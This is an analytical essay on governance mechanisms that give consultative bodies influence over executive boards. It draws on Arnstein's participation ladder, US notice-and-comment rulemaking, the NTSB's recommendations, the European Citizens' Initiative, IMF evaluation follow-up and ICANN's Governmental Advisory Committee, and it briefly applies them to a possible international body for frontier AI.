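# Mechanisms that turn consultation into influence over executive bodies

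## What separates being consulted from having influence?

Consultation means asking for the views of people, groups or states who will not take the decision themselves. International organisations often consult, and many have both a small executive body, such as a board or council, that makes decisions and a wider consultative body that may advise or object but cannot decide. For example, governments advise the board of ICANN, the corporation that coordinates the internet's domain names, through a committee. At the United Nations, the fifteen states on the Security Council can bind the rest. The General Assembly, which includes all 193 members, can debate the Council's work and has routinely debated each veto since 2022, but it cannot overrule the Council.

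The legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguishes two kinds of participation in *Addressing Problems of Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance* (2014). In decisional participation, or "vote", a member votes or otherwise shares in making the decision. In non-decisional participation, or "voice", an outsider may attend, comment or sit on an advisory panel.

*A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Sherry Arnstein, 1969) is the classic account of how little influence people can have when they are consulted. Arnstein, who had been chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor neighbourhoods, ranked the practices of such programmes on eight rungs by how much power citizens had over the result. On the two lowest, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win residents over or correct their attitudes. Arnstein classes the next three, informing, consultation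 and placation, as tokenism. People hear and are heard, and at the placation rung they may advise at length, but officials keep the right to judge the advice. On the top three rungs, residents bargain over the plan (partnership), hold most of the seats (delegated power) or run the programme (citizen control). A meeting in New Haven illustrates the middle of the ladder. Officials who had already written a grant proposal told 300 residents that the meeting was itself participation in planning, then asked for a show of hands for and against a health clinic.

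Arnstein uses "tokenism" broadly. Strictly, tokenism is consultation that has no chance of changing the decision, and some of her own cases don't fit that definition. In Denver, planners assumed that residents overcharged by local shops needed consumer education. The residents replied that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to replace the classes with new credit institutions. Consultation has influence more easily when planners are well-meaning but ignorant, as they were here.

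Residents had a harder time gaining influence in Philadelphia, where the city had prepared an application of more than 400 pages before it called community leaders together to endorse it. The leaders threatened a neighbourhood protest against the application unless they got a couple of weeks to review it. The city agreed, sent the residents' own text on participation to Washington word for word, and gave their organisation five of the eleven seats on the policy committee. Information had been enough in Denver, but Philadelphia's residents had to threaten the city's funding. A consultative body can rarely count on planners as open as Denver's, so its influence depends largely on whether its rules supply some of the pressure that the Philadelphia residents had to improvise.

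### Why the vote stays with a few

The most obvious way to give consulted groups influence is to give them a vote, but Stewart sees three obstacles. The founders of a regulatory body supply its money and authority and are unwilling to share control. Specialised bodies also depend on a core of members who know the subject and share the mission, and each added constituency makes agreement slower and harder. Finally, diffuse groups such as consumers have no obvious representative to cast the vote.

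Stewart writes about groups and individuals and sets weaker states aside as a different problem. States have one advantage, since their governments can already represent them, but the other obstacles remain. A council of 190 states is slow, and powerful members who expect to lose votes in it can stay away or leave. Often, the institution can exist only if voting is limited to a few members.

This harms the people consulted in two ways. First, they lose influence over the incentives of those who decide. Stewart calls the result "disregard", meaning that global regulators systematically give more weight to powerful states and well-organised economic interests, which control the budgets, appointments and supervision. Second, officials can use their participation to justify the decision. Arnstein complained that participation lets officials claim to have considered all sides while only some sides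 benefit, and Stewart reports the same charge of window dressing against the advisory roles that economic regulators offer NGOs.

Stewart nevertheless concludes that marginal groups generally do better with formal procedures, because the alternative is informal access, which the well-connected dominate. His evidence is mixed. When the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, opened its drafts to public comment, large banks sent most of the comments and NGOs hardly took part.

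### Accountability, and to whom

The element missing from mere consultation is usually called accountability. Mark Bovens defines the term narrowly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Under his definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. Consultation doesn't meet this definition because it comes before the decision and nobody has to justify anything afterwards. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity. Bovens also counts ombudsmen who can only make recommendations, because a parliament may act on those recommendations.

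Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, ask who is entitled to be the forum that holds an actor to account. Under their delegation model, it is whoever entrusted the actor with power, and under their participation model, it is whoever feels the effects. National elections satisfy both models, since voters confer the power and live with the results, but no international organisation has an equivalent. The World Bank answers closely to the governments that fund it and control its board, and much more loosely to the poor people in whose name it lends. Grant and Keohane therefore reject the common charge that such organisations are unaccountable, arguing that they are accountable mainly to powerful states. Being affected is also not enough to entitle someone to a say, since anyone who buys petrol could then claim a place in the deliberations of OPEC,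 the oil exporters' organisation.

Grant and Keohane list reputation among seven mechanisms of accountability. Stewart leaves it off his list because no identifiable person has a right to invoke it, though he grants that its effects can be powerful. This disagreement matters a great deal because a consultative body of weaker states often has little besides reputation to work with.

The gap between those who make decisions about artificial intelligence and those who live with them is unusually wide, because a few states and companies hold the most capable systems while all states bear the effects. Grant and Keohane point out that states and multinational firms, unlike international organisations, did not acquire their power by delegation, so nobody can remove it by withdrawing a mandate. They add that small, poor countries lack the capacity to hold powerful actors to account consistently.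 A frontier AI body, meaning an international institution that makes or coordinates rules for the most capable AI systems, would need the holders of those systems as members, and they would probably insist on keeping control of decisions. Other states would probably be offered universal consultation, a right to be heard that is open to every state whatever its capabilities. UN bodies on AI already provide something like this. How much influence it gives states depends on the rules that come with it.

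### Five things a rule can change

A rule can give a consulted body more influence without giving it a vote. It can change what triggers a duty, what the executive must disclose, the consequences of refusing advice, how long refusal takes, and who checks compliance. Suppose a fisheries organisation has 120 member states and a nine-member board. The board plans to close a fishing ground in January, but the assembly of all members advises it to wait a year because several small coastal states have no other income. With no rule governing how it must treat this advice, the board thanks the assembly and closes the ground as planned.

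Suppose the statutes require the board to consider the assembly's formal advice and reply within 60 days of its adoption. This duty to respond prevents the board from ignoring the advice, although a one-sentence reply is enough. The event that creates the duty is called the trigger. Here, the trigger is the adoption of advice, which requires a majority in the assembly. If the trigger were a fixed date or an act of the board itself, the small coastal states would not have to assemble a majority before getting an answer.

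Next, a reason-giving duty requires the board to publish its reasons for refusing, along with the fish-stock data behind them. If the data suggest that the stock would survive another season, the refusal is awkward to defend. A related rule, mandatory reporting, makes the board account for its actions to the whole membership at fixed times or after a set event. The World Bank's Inspection Panel hears complaints about Bank projects. Stewart cites Hale's finding that in over half the panel's cases, the release of information alone affected the Bank's behaviour. But openness can make compromise harder, and security bodies avoid giving reasons in order to protect speed and confidentiality.

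A rejection threshold makes it harder for an executive body to reject advice. The board normally needs five votes to make a decision, but it now needs six to depart from the assembly's advice. If the board splits five to four against the advice, the advice prevails unless the majority wins over one more member, probably by making a concession to the coastal states. If all nine members want the closure, the threshold makes no difference.

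Under a suspensive veto, the assembly cannot block the closure permanently, but it can postpone it for six months or force a second vote. The board will bargain if it wants to protect this season's stock, but if it is patient it will wait out the delay.

The last rule creates a reviewer (a court, panel or evaluator) that can judge whether the board met its duty. Without one, the board judges its own reply. In an example from Stewart, the Court of Arbitration for Sport set aside an athlete's disqualification because the boxing authorities had departed from their earlier rules without justification. A reviewer can enforce only the duty the board has, so if the statutes require only reasons, it cannot overturn a poor decision that has adequate reasons.

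These rules also differ in when they take effect. Grant and Keohane use "accountability" only for exposure, judgement and sanction after the fact. They distinguish it from checks and balances, which make one actor depend on another's cooperation beforehand. Reporting and review are mostly forms of accountability. Thresholds and delay are closer to checks because they apply before a decision is final, which is a reason to prefer them when the decision would be hard to undo.

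### Why counting accepted advice misleads

An actor has influence only if what it wanted helped to produce the outcome, as Dür (2008) explains in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*. Counting how often an executive follows the advice it receives therefore doesn't show how much influence that advice had. If the fisheries board accepts eight pieces of advice out of ten, six of those eight may have recommended what it meant to do anyway.

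The opposite error, overlooking influence that did occur, is harder to catch. A board that expects an objection may write the extra year into its first draft. The assembly then has nothing to object to, and the minutes contain no advice, refusal or other sign of influence, even though the rule changed the proposal. This is anticipatory adjustment, a change the executive makes to a proposal beforehand to avoid an objection. Bovens expects it of many actors who must later face a forum. In Dür's example, the European Commission probably allows for the reaction of farm lobbies before it proposes a reform of the EU's Common Agricultural Policy, so a powerful lobby may need to do little visible lobbying.

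Counting successful amendments can greatly understate the influence of members outside the government in the British Parliament. In *Actors, Motivations and Outcomes in the Legislative Process*, Russell, Gover and colleagues tracked 4,361 amendments to 12 government bills from 2005 to 2012. Ministers proposed 886, of which 839 passed. Other members proposed 3,475, of which Parliament accepted 125 and later reversed 99. Only 26 of these, or about 0.7 per cent, survived, which would suggest that members outside the government had almost no influence.

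The researchers then linked amendments with the same aim across the stages of each bill, and interviewed more than 120 people in and around the process. Most ministerial amendments had little substance, and 60 per cent of the substantive ones followed pressure from parliamentarians outside the government. Of the 476 linked sets that contributed to a change of policy, 294 began with someone other than a minister. Many of the amendments that appeared to fail should not be counted as failures, because opposition members freely admitted proposing amendments only to extract information or signal a position. The comparison with consultative bodies is limited because Parliament can vote a bill down, which gives ministers more reason to listen than a board that receives only advice.

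Dür compares three ways to measure influence that improve on a simple count, and all have flaws. One is to trace a decision step by step, but private talks leave gaps, and researchers can easily mistake a lack of evidence for a lack of influence. It is also unclear what should count as influence. One case study judged an oil-shipping lobby not particularly influential even though the EU had dropped a compensation fund that the lobby opposed. Another way is to ask the participants, which is quick but measures perceptions of influence. On European trade policy, for example, NGOs and business each say the other has the influence.

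The third way is to compare the outcome with what each side wanted. This method can handle many cases at once, but a group may get its wish because the public shared it, and a group that seems to have lost may have prevented something worse. Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall show in *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* that the choice among such measures affects the findings. Dür recommends combining methods. For rules on consultation, the strongest evidence is a comparison of the same executive before and after a rule took effect, or a documented reversal by an executive that had no other reason to change its position.

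## When does a duty to respond and give reasons change decisions?

A duty to respond is the mildest rule that can accompany consultation. The executive can still refuse, so the duty can influence decisions only through the work of answering and through what other people do with the answer. Its influence depends heavily on how the duty is drafted, and US transport law is an unusually complete example. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but does not regulate. It sends safety recommendations to those who can act on them, including agencies of the Transportation Department such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Congress has required the department to answer since 1975.

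The U.S. Code's *Title 49* requires the Secretary of Transportation to respond within 90 days of receiving a recommendation from the NTSB. The NTSB can therefore trigger the duty by itself, and the duty falls on a single official whom Congress can question. The Secretary must adopt the whole recommendation, adopt part of it, or refuse it, and cannot merely promise to consider it. The response must include a timetable for whatever the department accepts and detailed reasons for whatever it rejects. The NTSB must publish every recommendation and response in a free online database.

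The statute is weaker on silence, since it attaches no penalty to a late reply. But in 2003 Congress required the NTSB to notify two congressional committees if a report on passenger vans, railway crossings or medical certificates for commercial drivers was 30 days late. The statute also names no court or panel to review the replies. The NTSB rates them itself, and the Secretary sends Congress a yearly report on airline recommendations that the department has refused or not finished, explaining each missed deadline.

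Three other regimes have the same parts but put different people in charge of checking the answer: US rulemaking, the European Citizens' Initiative (a petition to the European Commission) and the follow-up to evaluations at the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

| | US rulemaking | NTSB recommendations | European Citizens' Initiative | IMF evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A significant comment on a draft rule | A recommendation | A million signatures, with minimum numbers in seven EU states | The Executive Board's endorsement of a recommendation |
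| Who answers | The agency writing the rule | The Secretary of Transportation | The European Commission | IMF management |
| Deadline | None, but the answer must come with the final rule | 90 days | Six months | Six months |
| Required content | Reasons that meet the comment | Yes, partly or no, with a timetable or reasons | Conclusions, any planned action, and reasons | Actions, a timeline and costs |
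| Who checks | Courts, which can set the rule aside | The NTSB, by public rating, and Congress | EU courts, for manifest errors | Internal auditors and the Board |

A duty to respond and give reasons could change a decision because somebody has to read the advice before answering it, which helps when officials didn't know something, like the planners in Denver. Writing reasons can also expose a weak case to colleagues and opponents, and it leaves a record that a reviewer can test later. But officials can prevent all of these effects by sending a stock reply that would fit almost any advice.

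### Rules that a court can strike down

A US agency that wants to issue a regulation must normally publish a draft, accept written comments from anyone, and issue the final rule with what the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 calls a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. Lawyers call this notice and comment. The Act doesn't mention replies to comments. Judges added a duty to reply because the Act tells them to set aside arbitrary rules, and they could hardly tell whether a rule was arbitrary if the agency had ignored the main objections to it.

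In *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), for example, a federal appeals court refused to enforce a food-safety rule against a company that smoked whitefish. Commenters had warned that the required heating would make whitefish unsaleable, and the Food and Drug Administration had never answered them. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that agencies must respond to significant comments. They need not answer trivial ones, and ten thousand copies of the same letter raise one issue and need one reply. (An ICANN review panel faulted that corporation's Board on similar grounds, for lack of reasons of its own, in the dispute over the .amazon domain.)

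The duty to respond can stop a national policy. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), states and companies challenged a plan by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to cut smog-forming pollution that drifts across state borders. The EPA had worked out the cuts for 23 states together. Commenters questioned what would happen if some states dropped out, and other rulings had removed twelve by the time the case reached the Supreme Court. The EPA had written that the plan would still apply to the remaining states, but had not explained why the same cuts would still make sense. The Court voted five to four to suspend enforcement against the challengers. Justice Barrett, dissenting, thought the commenters had barely raised the point and the EPA's method did not depend on the number of states.

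An agency that loses in court can often reissue the same decision with better reasons. Schuck and Elliott (1990), in *To the Chevron Station*, followed up decisions that federal appeals courts had sent back to agencies in the mid-1980s. The challengers eventually won major changes in about 40 per cent of cases, which is a high rate given that the courts often only require the agency to reconsider. The chance that an average comment will succeed may be different, because the figure covers many kinds of agency decisions and the challengers had picked cases they thought worth the expense.

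A duty to give reasons can lead an executive to issue a rule it did not want, if it cannot defend its reasons for having none. This happened with airbags in the United States. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a rule requiring cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts, arguing that manufacturers planned to fit belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that this did not justify dropping airbags, an option the agency had not considered. The following year the same administration issued a new rule phasing in automatic protection, which it would withdraw only if enough states passed seat-belt laws.

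Agencies sometimes leave public comments unanswered when they don't have to respond. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, studied this in *Agencies Could Take Additional Steps to Respond to Public Comments* (2012). Agencies can sometimes skip the draft stage, for instance in an emergency, and ask for comments after the rule is final. In a sample of 123 major rules issued this way, agencies requested comments on 77. On 26 of those, they neither issued a follow-up rule nor responded in any other way. The same agencies routinely answer comments on their drafts. The gap suggests that officials answer largely because they must, though rules issued in a hurry differ from other rules.

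### Whose comments change rules

Everyone can comment on equal terms, but some commenters benefit more than others from the duty to respond. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee 2006) examined over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, comparing the changes commenters asked for with the differences between the draft and final rules. It found that only business commenters influenced the final text, and that their influence grew with their share of the comments. But *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (Golden 1998), an earlier and smaller study of 11 rules from three agencies, found that business did much of the commenting but had no undue influence over the results.

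Both studies measure agreement between requests and outcomes, so they have the weaknesses that Dür describes. Neither measures what companies achieved before the draft appeared. Yackee and Yackee have the larger sample, though, and their result is what we would expect given how courts enforce the duty. Agencies fear comments that could get a rule struck down in court, and these usually contain technical data and come from someone able to pay for a lawsuit. Large banks had the same advantages when the Basel Committee opened its drafts to comment, although they had no court to back them. Judicial review may therefore give comments more influence overall while leaving that influence about as unequal as before, or making it more so.

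### Does review make agencies slow?

Critics object that agencies facing this kind of review will spend years preparing each rule to withstand every conceivable comment, or stop making rules. McGarity (1992) popularised the term "ossification" for this problem in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*. The best-known example is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets standards for cars. Mashaw and Harfst argue in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that after courts overturned some of its early standards, the agency largely stopped writing ambitious ones and turned to recalling defective cars. Recalls were much easier to defend in court but did less for safety.

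Yackee and Yackee (2012) found less cause for alarm in a broader study, *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, which covered rulemaking at the Interior Department from 1950 to 1990, before and after courts tightened their review. The department kept issuing many rules, and fairly quickly, so they concluded that ossification was neither serious nor widespread. Pierce replied the same year, in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, that most of these rules were minor and that the complaint had always been about important and contested ones.

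Pierce has a point. The 16 significant rules that the Government Accountability Office traced in 2009 had taken about four years on average, and one had taken nearly 14. Nobody can say how much of that time was due to courts, because the rules also went through economic analysis and White House review. The studies suggest that judicial review delays routine business little but may add years to the decisions that matter most. Such delays would be a bigger problem for an executive body that has to act quickly than they were for the Interior Department.

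### Replies that the adviser rates in public

The NTSB's own board, rather than a judge, classifies each Transportation Department reply as acceptable or unacceptable and decides whether to close the recommendation or keep it open. According to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the NTSB closed 113 recommendations that year as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page, which counts each recommendation once, gives 67 and 9.

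These figures overstate the regime's success, because a recommendation that an agency resists can stay open for years without counting as a failure. At the end of 2025, 197 recommendations to the Transportation Department's agencies and the Coast Guard were open with an unacceptable response, while the same bodies had carried out 36 acceptably during the year. The highway safety agency in Mashaw and Harfst's account had the most open recommendations with an unacceptable response, at 62, followed by the FAA with 60. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* counted 1,396 recommendations to the FAA since 2000. Nearly a quarter ended in a rating of unacceptable action or were replaced by a new recommendation after another crash.

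The NTSB also sends recommendations to companies, states and others whom the 90-day rule does not bind, which allows a rough comparison. In 2025 it closed 33 recommendations to the Transportation Department's agencies, 27 of them (82 per cent) as acceptable. It closed 92 to all other recipients, 86 of them (93 per cent) as acceptable. The department was therefore not more compliant than recipients with no duty to reply. It does face harder requests, since a company can often comply by rewriting a manual, while an agency may need to go through notice-and-comment rulemaking.

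Under the statute, an agency that disagrees with an NTSB recommendation is supposed to refuse it and explain why, but agencies can get around this duty by saying that existing or recent measures already meet the recommendation. In 2025, the NTSB closed seven recommendations to the department's agencies and the Coast Guard because it found the responses unacceptable, and in six of those cases the agency had responded this way. The FAA, asked to alert its inspectors to the risks of airlines in upheaval, pointed to a staff bulletin it had sent out before the NTSB made the request. The Coast Guard, asked in 2012 to bring its post-accident testing of civilian staff into line with federal rules, cited a policy that covered drugs but not alcohol.

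The FAA gave almost identical replies to two NTSB recommendations, one for guidance to help inspectors oversee certain exempted flights and the other for a single set of national standards for commercial air tours. According to the NTSB's summaries, the FAA began both replies by defending its definition of "aerial work", which was the subject of a third recommendation. It then cited a new rule on safety management and promised guidance for inspectors. This was at least relevant to the first recommendation, but it did not answer the second. The NTSB wrote back that safety management was no substitute for national standards, and closed both recommendations because the FAA did not intend to act.

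The rating therefore exposed a stock reply, but the FAA kept its policy. Exposure works better when the public is paying attention. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. When urgent recommendations followed in March, the Transportation Secretary acted on them immediately. The final report, in early 2026, made 50 more recommendations. Six months later the NTSB's chair complained that many of the serious safety gaps were no closer to being solved.

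By then the NTSB had turned to Congress. AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* reports that the board urged the House and Senate to reconcile their rival bills and require equipment that shows pilots the aircraft around them. In simulations, this equipment could have warned the pilots 59 seconds before the collision. Lawmakers can draw on the published record of recommendations and refusals, but they have to be the ones to compel action.

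### A million signatures and a reasoned refusal

The European Citizens' Initiative is much harder to trigger. Organisers need a million signatures, with minimum numbers in at least a quarter of member states, to ask the European Commission to propose a law. Under Regulation 2019/788, the Commission then has six months to set out its legal and political conclusions, the action it intends to take, "if any", and its reasons for acting or not. It must also meet the organisers, who present their case at a public hearing in the European Parliament. Organisers use the initiative to request a new proposal, whereas national parliaments use the "yellow card" to make the Commission review one it has already made.

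Courts can review the Commission's reply, but only lightly. The organisers of One of Us, who wanted to end EU funding for activities that destroy human embryos, collected about 1.7 million signatures and sued after the Commission declined to propose a law in 2014. They lost in the General Court in 2018 and in the Court of Justice in 2019. The Commission must give reasons, but the judges held that it keeps its discretion over whether to propose a law and that they would check its assessment only for manifest errors. An American court would examine the same reasons more closely if a US agency gave them.

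The Commission answered ten initiatives between 2014 and the end of 2023, too few for statistical analysis. At least two contributed to new laws, though the organisers of both got less than they had asked for. Right2Water asked for a legal right to water and sanitation and got a 2020 directive that requires states to improve access to drinking water. The organisers of an initiative to ban the weedkiller glyphosate did not get the ban, but the Commission proposed, and the EU adopted, a law that opened industry's safety studies to the public.

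Two of the ten initiatives show why the formal reply is a poor measure of influence. Right2Water probably made its largest gain in June 2013, when it was still collecting signatures and the Commission did not yet have a duty to respond. After protests that a planned law on public concessions would encourage privatisation, the Commission agreed to exclude water from it. End the Cage Age received about the best reply possible in 2021, a promise to propose a ban on caged farming by the end of 2023, but the Commission missed that deadline. The Regulation sets a time limit for the reply but not for keeping the promises in it.

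### Auditors who count completed actions

The IMF has gone furthest in following up on promises. Its Independent Evaluation Office, founded in 2001, examines the Fund's work and makes recommendations to the Executive Board, which represents the member states. At first nothing obliged the staff to act on them. An outside panel found in 2006 that follow-up was entirely in management's hands. In 2007 the Board began requiring management to produce an implementation plan for each set of recommendations the Board endorses, and a yearly report to the Board on how the plans are carried out. Since about 2013, the plans have been due within six months. The IMF's internal auditors, who have written the yearly report since 2014, report to the Managing Director, whose staff they are checking.

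Only recommendations the Board endorses need a plan, which weakens the requirement. Before the Board meets, the Managing Director circulates a written view on each recommendation, and a director who says nothing counts as agreeing with that view. Directors' silence can therefore help management get rid of advice it dislikes, whereas in most consultations silence hurts the executive that fails to answer.

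The Board has seldom used this freedom to refuse. *Gaining Traction*, a study by Bal Gündüz published by the evaluation office itself, reviewed 16 evaluations completed between 2011 and 2021. Of their 75 recommendations, the Board endorsed 56 in full and 15 with qualifications, and rejected 4. It rejected three of those four because existing policies already covered the point, as the FAA tends to do. Management promised 185 actions in response and had carried out 128 of them, about 70 per cent, by 2022.

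Bal Gündüz then checked whether the actions matched the advice by scoring every recommendation and action on two scales. One ran from inputs, such as staff time, through outputs and outcomes to final impact. The other rated how deeply the IMF would have to change. The recommendations mostly called for deep change and were spread across outputs and outcomes, while the actions were overwhelmingly outputs and mostly involved moderate or shallow change. Often management promised to write a policy paper that would take the recommendation into account, without committing to any conclusion. Once the Board had discussed and approved the paper, the auditors marked the action complete, and nobody formally checked whether the new policy followed the advice.

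Tighter rules may have made this worse. In 2018 another outside panel asked for specific, measurable and time-bound commitments. In the plans that followed the evaluations of 2019 to 2021, no action aimed at an outcome and most were shallow, even though the recommendations had become more ambitious. Only a handful of evaluations fall in that period, and the scores come from the office whose advice was at stake. Still, managers whom auditors will judge on completed actions have good reason to promise less, such as a paper instead of an outcome. Of the eight earlier actions that aimed at outcomes, managers completed five, and four of those took at least six years.

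The IMF's *Fifteenth Periodic Monitoring Report on the Status of Management Implementation Plans* (2025) also does not assess whether the actions it tracks solve the problem, according to a footnote. Staff had completed 24 of 48 actions over the year, well above the recent average of 35 per cent, and 16 of the remaining 24 were overdue. Staff closed four actions on working with the World Bank and on programme design with a single review, which concluded that the existing arrangements broadly work well. Directors questioned whether another completed action, a new measure of how long staff stay on a country team, would secure the continuity that the evaluators had wanted.

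The 2018 panel, whose report the IMF published, warned that evaluation could become "routinized and bureaucratized", changing only measured activity. *Managing Risks through Transparent Accountability* (García-Silva, Sembene and Jin, 2024) draws on interviews with directors, staff and outsiders for the latest external review. As a remedy, it proposes giving the evaluation office a formal say on whether plans and follow-up stay true to the recommendations. The office already comments on draft plans but has no part in reviewing the policy papers that come out of them. The proposal would move the IMF closer to the NTSB's system, in which the adviser judges the response to its recommendations.

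### What the comparison can show

Success rates are a poor guide to how well each reviewer works. The NTSB's 90 per cent, the IMF's 70 per cent and the Commission's two laws from ten initiatives measure different things, and the requests themselves differ even more. An accident investigator may want a clearer maintenance manual, while a million citizens may want to abolish an industry's way of farming. Advisers also adapt. All four of the IMF Board's outright rejections concerned evaluations from the early 2010s, and since then the evaluation office has worked harder to learn management's objections before drafting its advice. An acceptance rate could therefore rise because the executive is listening more or because the adviser is asking for less.

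Comparisons within one regime are safer, and they support fairly modest conclusions. US agencies left many comments unanswered when they had no duty to answer, so the duty produces replies. But replies don't necessarily lead to action. The Transportation Department's agencies, which must answer the NTSB, accepted a smaller share of its advice than recipients who need not. At the IMF, managers who had to make measurable promises seem to have made smaller ones. In each case officials adjusted to what the reviewer checked, which is a reason to have the reviewer compare the answer with the advice.

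Only the courts have a record of making unwilling executives reverse themselves, as with airbags, because they can overturn a decision as well as criticise the reasons for it. Light review, of the kind applied to One of Us in Luxembourg, has no comparable record. But strong review can delay important rules for years, and it mainly helps those who can afford evidence and lawyers. A court with strong review powers would be of little use to weaker states unless they could bring cases in their own right and had help paying for them.

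## How does ICANN make its Board answer to governments?

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) adds two stronger rules to the duty to give reasons: a rejection threshold and compulsory negotiation. ICANN is a non-profit company in California that decides, among other things, which top-level domains (the endings of internet addresses, such as .com or .org) can exist. Its Board has 16 voting directors. Governments have no vote on it but advise it through the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), which any national government may join.

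The GAC is therefore a working example of universal consultation, though it advises a private executive body whose rules commit it to private-sector leadership. Governments did not appoint the directors and cannot remove them on their own, but they can pass laws that bind the companies that run and sell domain names. This would give the Board some reason to listen to governments even if its rules did not address their advice.

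### From advice to final decision

Section 12.2(a) of ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) sets out the procedure. The amendments that the Empowered Community Administration (2026) certified in July 2026 concern other articles. Before the GAC gives any advice, the Board must tell the committee's chair in good time about proposals that raise public-policy issues and are out for public comment. Like the NTSB, the GAC can also start the process itself, by putting a matter to the Board.

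The Board must take the GAC's advice "duly into account" when drafting and adopting policy. If it decides to act against the advice, it must tell the GAC and give its reasons. These duties cover all GAC advice on public policy, even when the governments disagreed about it. Section 12.3 also requires the Board to answer formal advice from any of its advisory committees "in a timely manner", a looser deadline than the 90 days that US law gives the Transportation Secretary. The committees must put their advice clearly in writing and explain it.

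Two further duties apply only to what the Bylaws call GAC Consensus Advice, which the committee adopts by general agreement without formal objection. The Board can reject such advice only by a vote of at least 60 per cent. The Board and the GAC must then try, in good faith and without undue delay, to find a solution acceptable to both. If they fail, the Board can go ahead, but it must give its reasons again in the final decision. Governments keep whatever rights they have outside ICANN, so a government that disagrees with the decision can still legislate at home.

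Under the current text, the Board rejects the advice first and negotiates second. In practice, it has tended to announce that it may depart from the advice, then negotiate, and take its final vote at the end. In ICANN's *Board comments relating to GAC Advice*, sent while the current text was still under discussion, the Board asked to keep this flexible practice and avoid any new voting requirement. The order matters for bargaining because a Board that has already voted to reject the advice has shown that it can refuse, while one that has yet to vote may need to make a concession to the governments to win over doubtful directors.

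Panels of independent arbitrators can also review the ICANN Board's actions and declare that it broke the Bylaws. The retailer Amazon used one of these panels to reopen a decision that had favored the governments.

### The bargain of 2016

Before 2016 the Bylaws already required the Board to give notice and reasons when it rejected GAC advice, and to seek a mutually acceptable solution. They set no special threshold for rejecting the advice, and the duty to negotiate applied even when governments disagreed among themselves. The rules changed because the United States was about to give up its oversight of ICANN. A working group drawn from ICANN's communities, the CCWG-Accountability, had to design new checks on the Board, and it tested them against a series of hypothetical crises.

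In Stress Test 18, the GAC drops consensus and starts adopting advice by majority vote. CCWG-Accountability's *Annex 11* (2016) explains that this was plausible because some GAC members had said they wanted such a change, and a simple majority of the GAC could make it. The Board would then have had to negotiate over advice that many governments opposed, making it an arbiter between sovereign states. The NTIA, the US agency in charge of the handover, regarded the test as a direct check on one of its conditions, that governments should not gain a significantly larger role in ICANN's decisions.

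The working group first proposed keeping the duty to negotiate only for consensus advice. In its late-2015 draft, CCWG-Accountability's *Recommendation #12*, it argued that this would also give governments a strong incentive to keep seeking consensus. Several governments objected. The GAC pointed out that two earlier reviews had recommended requiring a two-thirds vote of the Board to reject its advice. That would have given GAC advice the same protection as policy recommendations from ICANN's own policy-making bodies.

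Several versions followed, but none won enough support. Brazil proposed a threshold of more than two-thirds and wanted the GAC to define consensus for itself. Denmark and other European governments proposed two tiers. The Board would need a two-thirds vote to reject advice that nobody had opposed, and an ordinary majority to reject advice that only "a very small minority" had opposed. It would have to negotiate in both cases. A third version dropped the higher threshold and covered any advice with broad support and no significant objection. The group then went back to two-thirds for full consensus advice, but that had also failed by January 2016.

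The settlement in February lowered the threshold to 60 per cent and took away the GAC's vote on challenges to Board decisions that the GAC had pressed for. The new rules had created an Empowered Community, in which five groups within ICANN, including the GAC, can together challenge certain Board decisions. Critics saw that governments could press the Board into a decision and then use their vote to protect it. Burr (2016), a lawyer at the domain registry company Neustar, called this "two bites at the apple" in *Recommendation 11, 2/3 board threshold, GAC consensus, and finishing* and suggested leaving the GAC out of the count to offset the two-thirds threshold then proposed.

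Under the final text, if GAC consensus advice was a material factor in a Board decision, the GAC may speak but not vote when the community challenges how the Board carries out that advice. Challenges that would normally need the support of four groups then need only three, which also helps the governments' opponents.

The deal slightly raised the threshold for the Board to reject advice on which all governments agreed, but it no longer required the Board to negotiate over advice that lacked full agreement. The working group stressed that the change created no new duty for the Board to consider, vote on or carry out GAC advice. It also admitted that support was not unanimous. Some dissenters thought the deal discriminated against the GAC, and others thought a committee whose advice had such privileged status should have no vote in the Empowered Community.

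Whether the GAC loses its vote depends on whether its advice made a difference. The Bylaws therefore require the Board, whenever a resolution agrees with GAC consensus advice, to decide whether the advice was a material factor and, if so, to say so in the resolution. This record is a useful by-product of the bargain, since few executives have to record that advice persuaded them. It is imperfect because the directors are judging their own motives and may prefer to say that they had reached the same view independently.

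### What 60 per cent adds

Under the Bylaws, a vote of the Board normally means a vote of the directors present, so the number of votes needed to reject consensus advice depends on how many attend.

| Directors present | Simple majority | 60 per cent | Two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| 15 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 14 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 12 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

When every director is present, the 60 per cent rule means that rejecting advice from the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) takes one more vote than before. Seven directors can now protect the advice, where eight were needed before. A two-thirds rule would have added a second vote, so the months of argument between two-thirds and 60 per cent were over a difference of one vote. An abstention has the same effect as a vote in the GAC's favour, because the director who abstains is still present.

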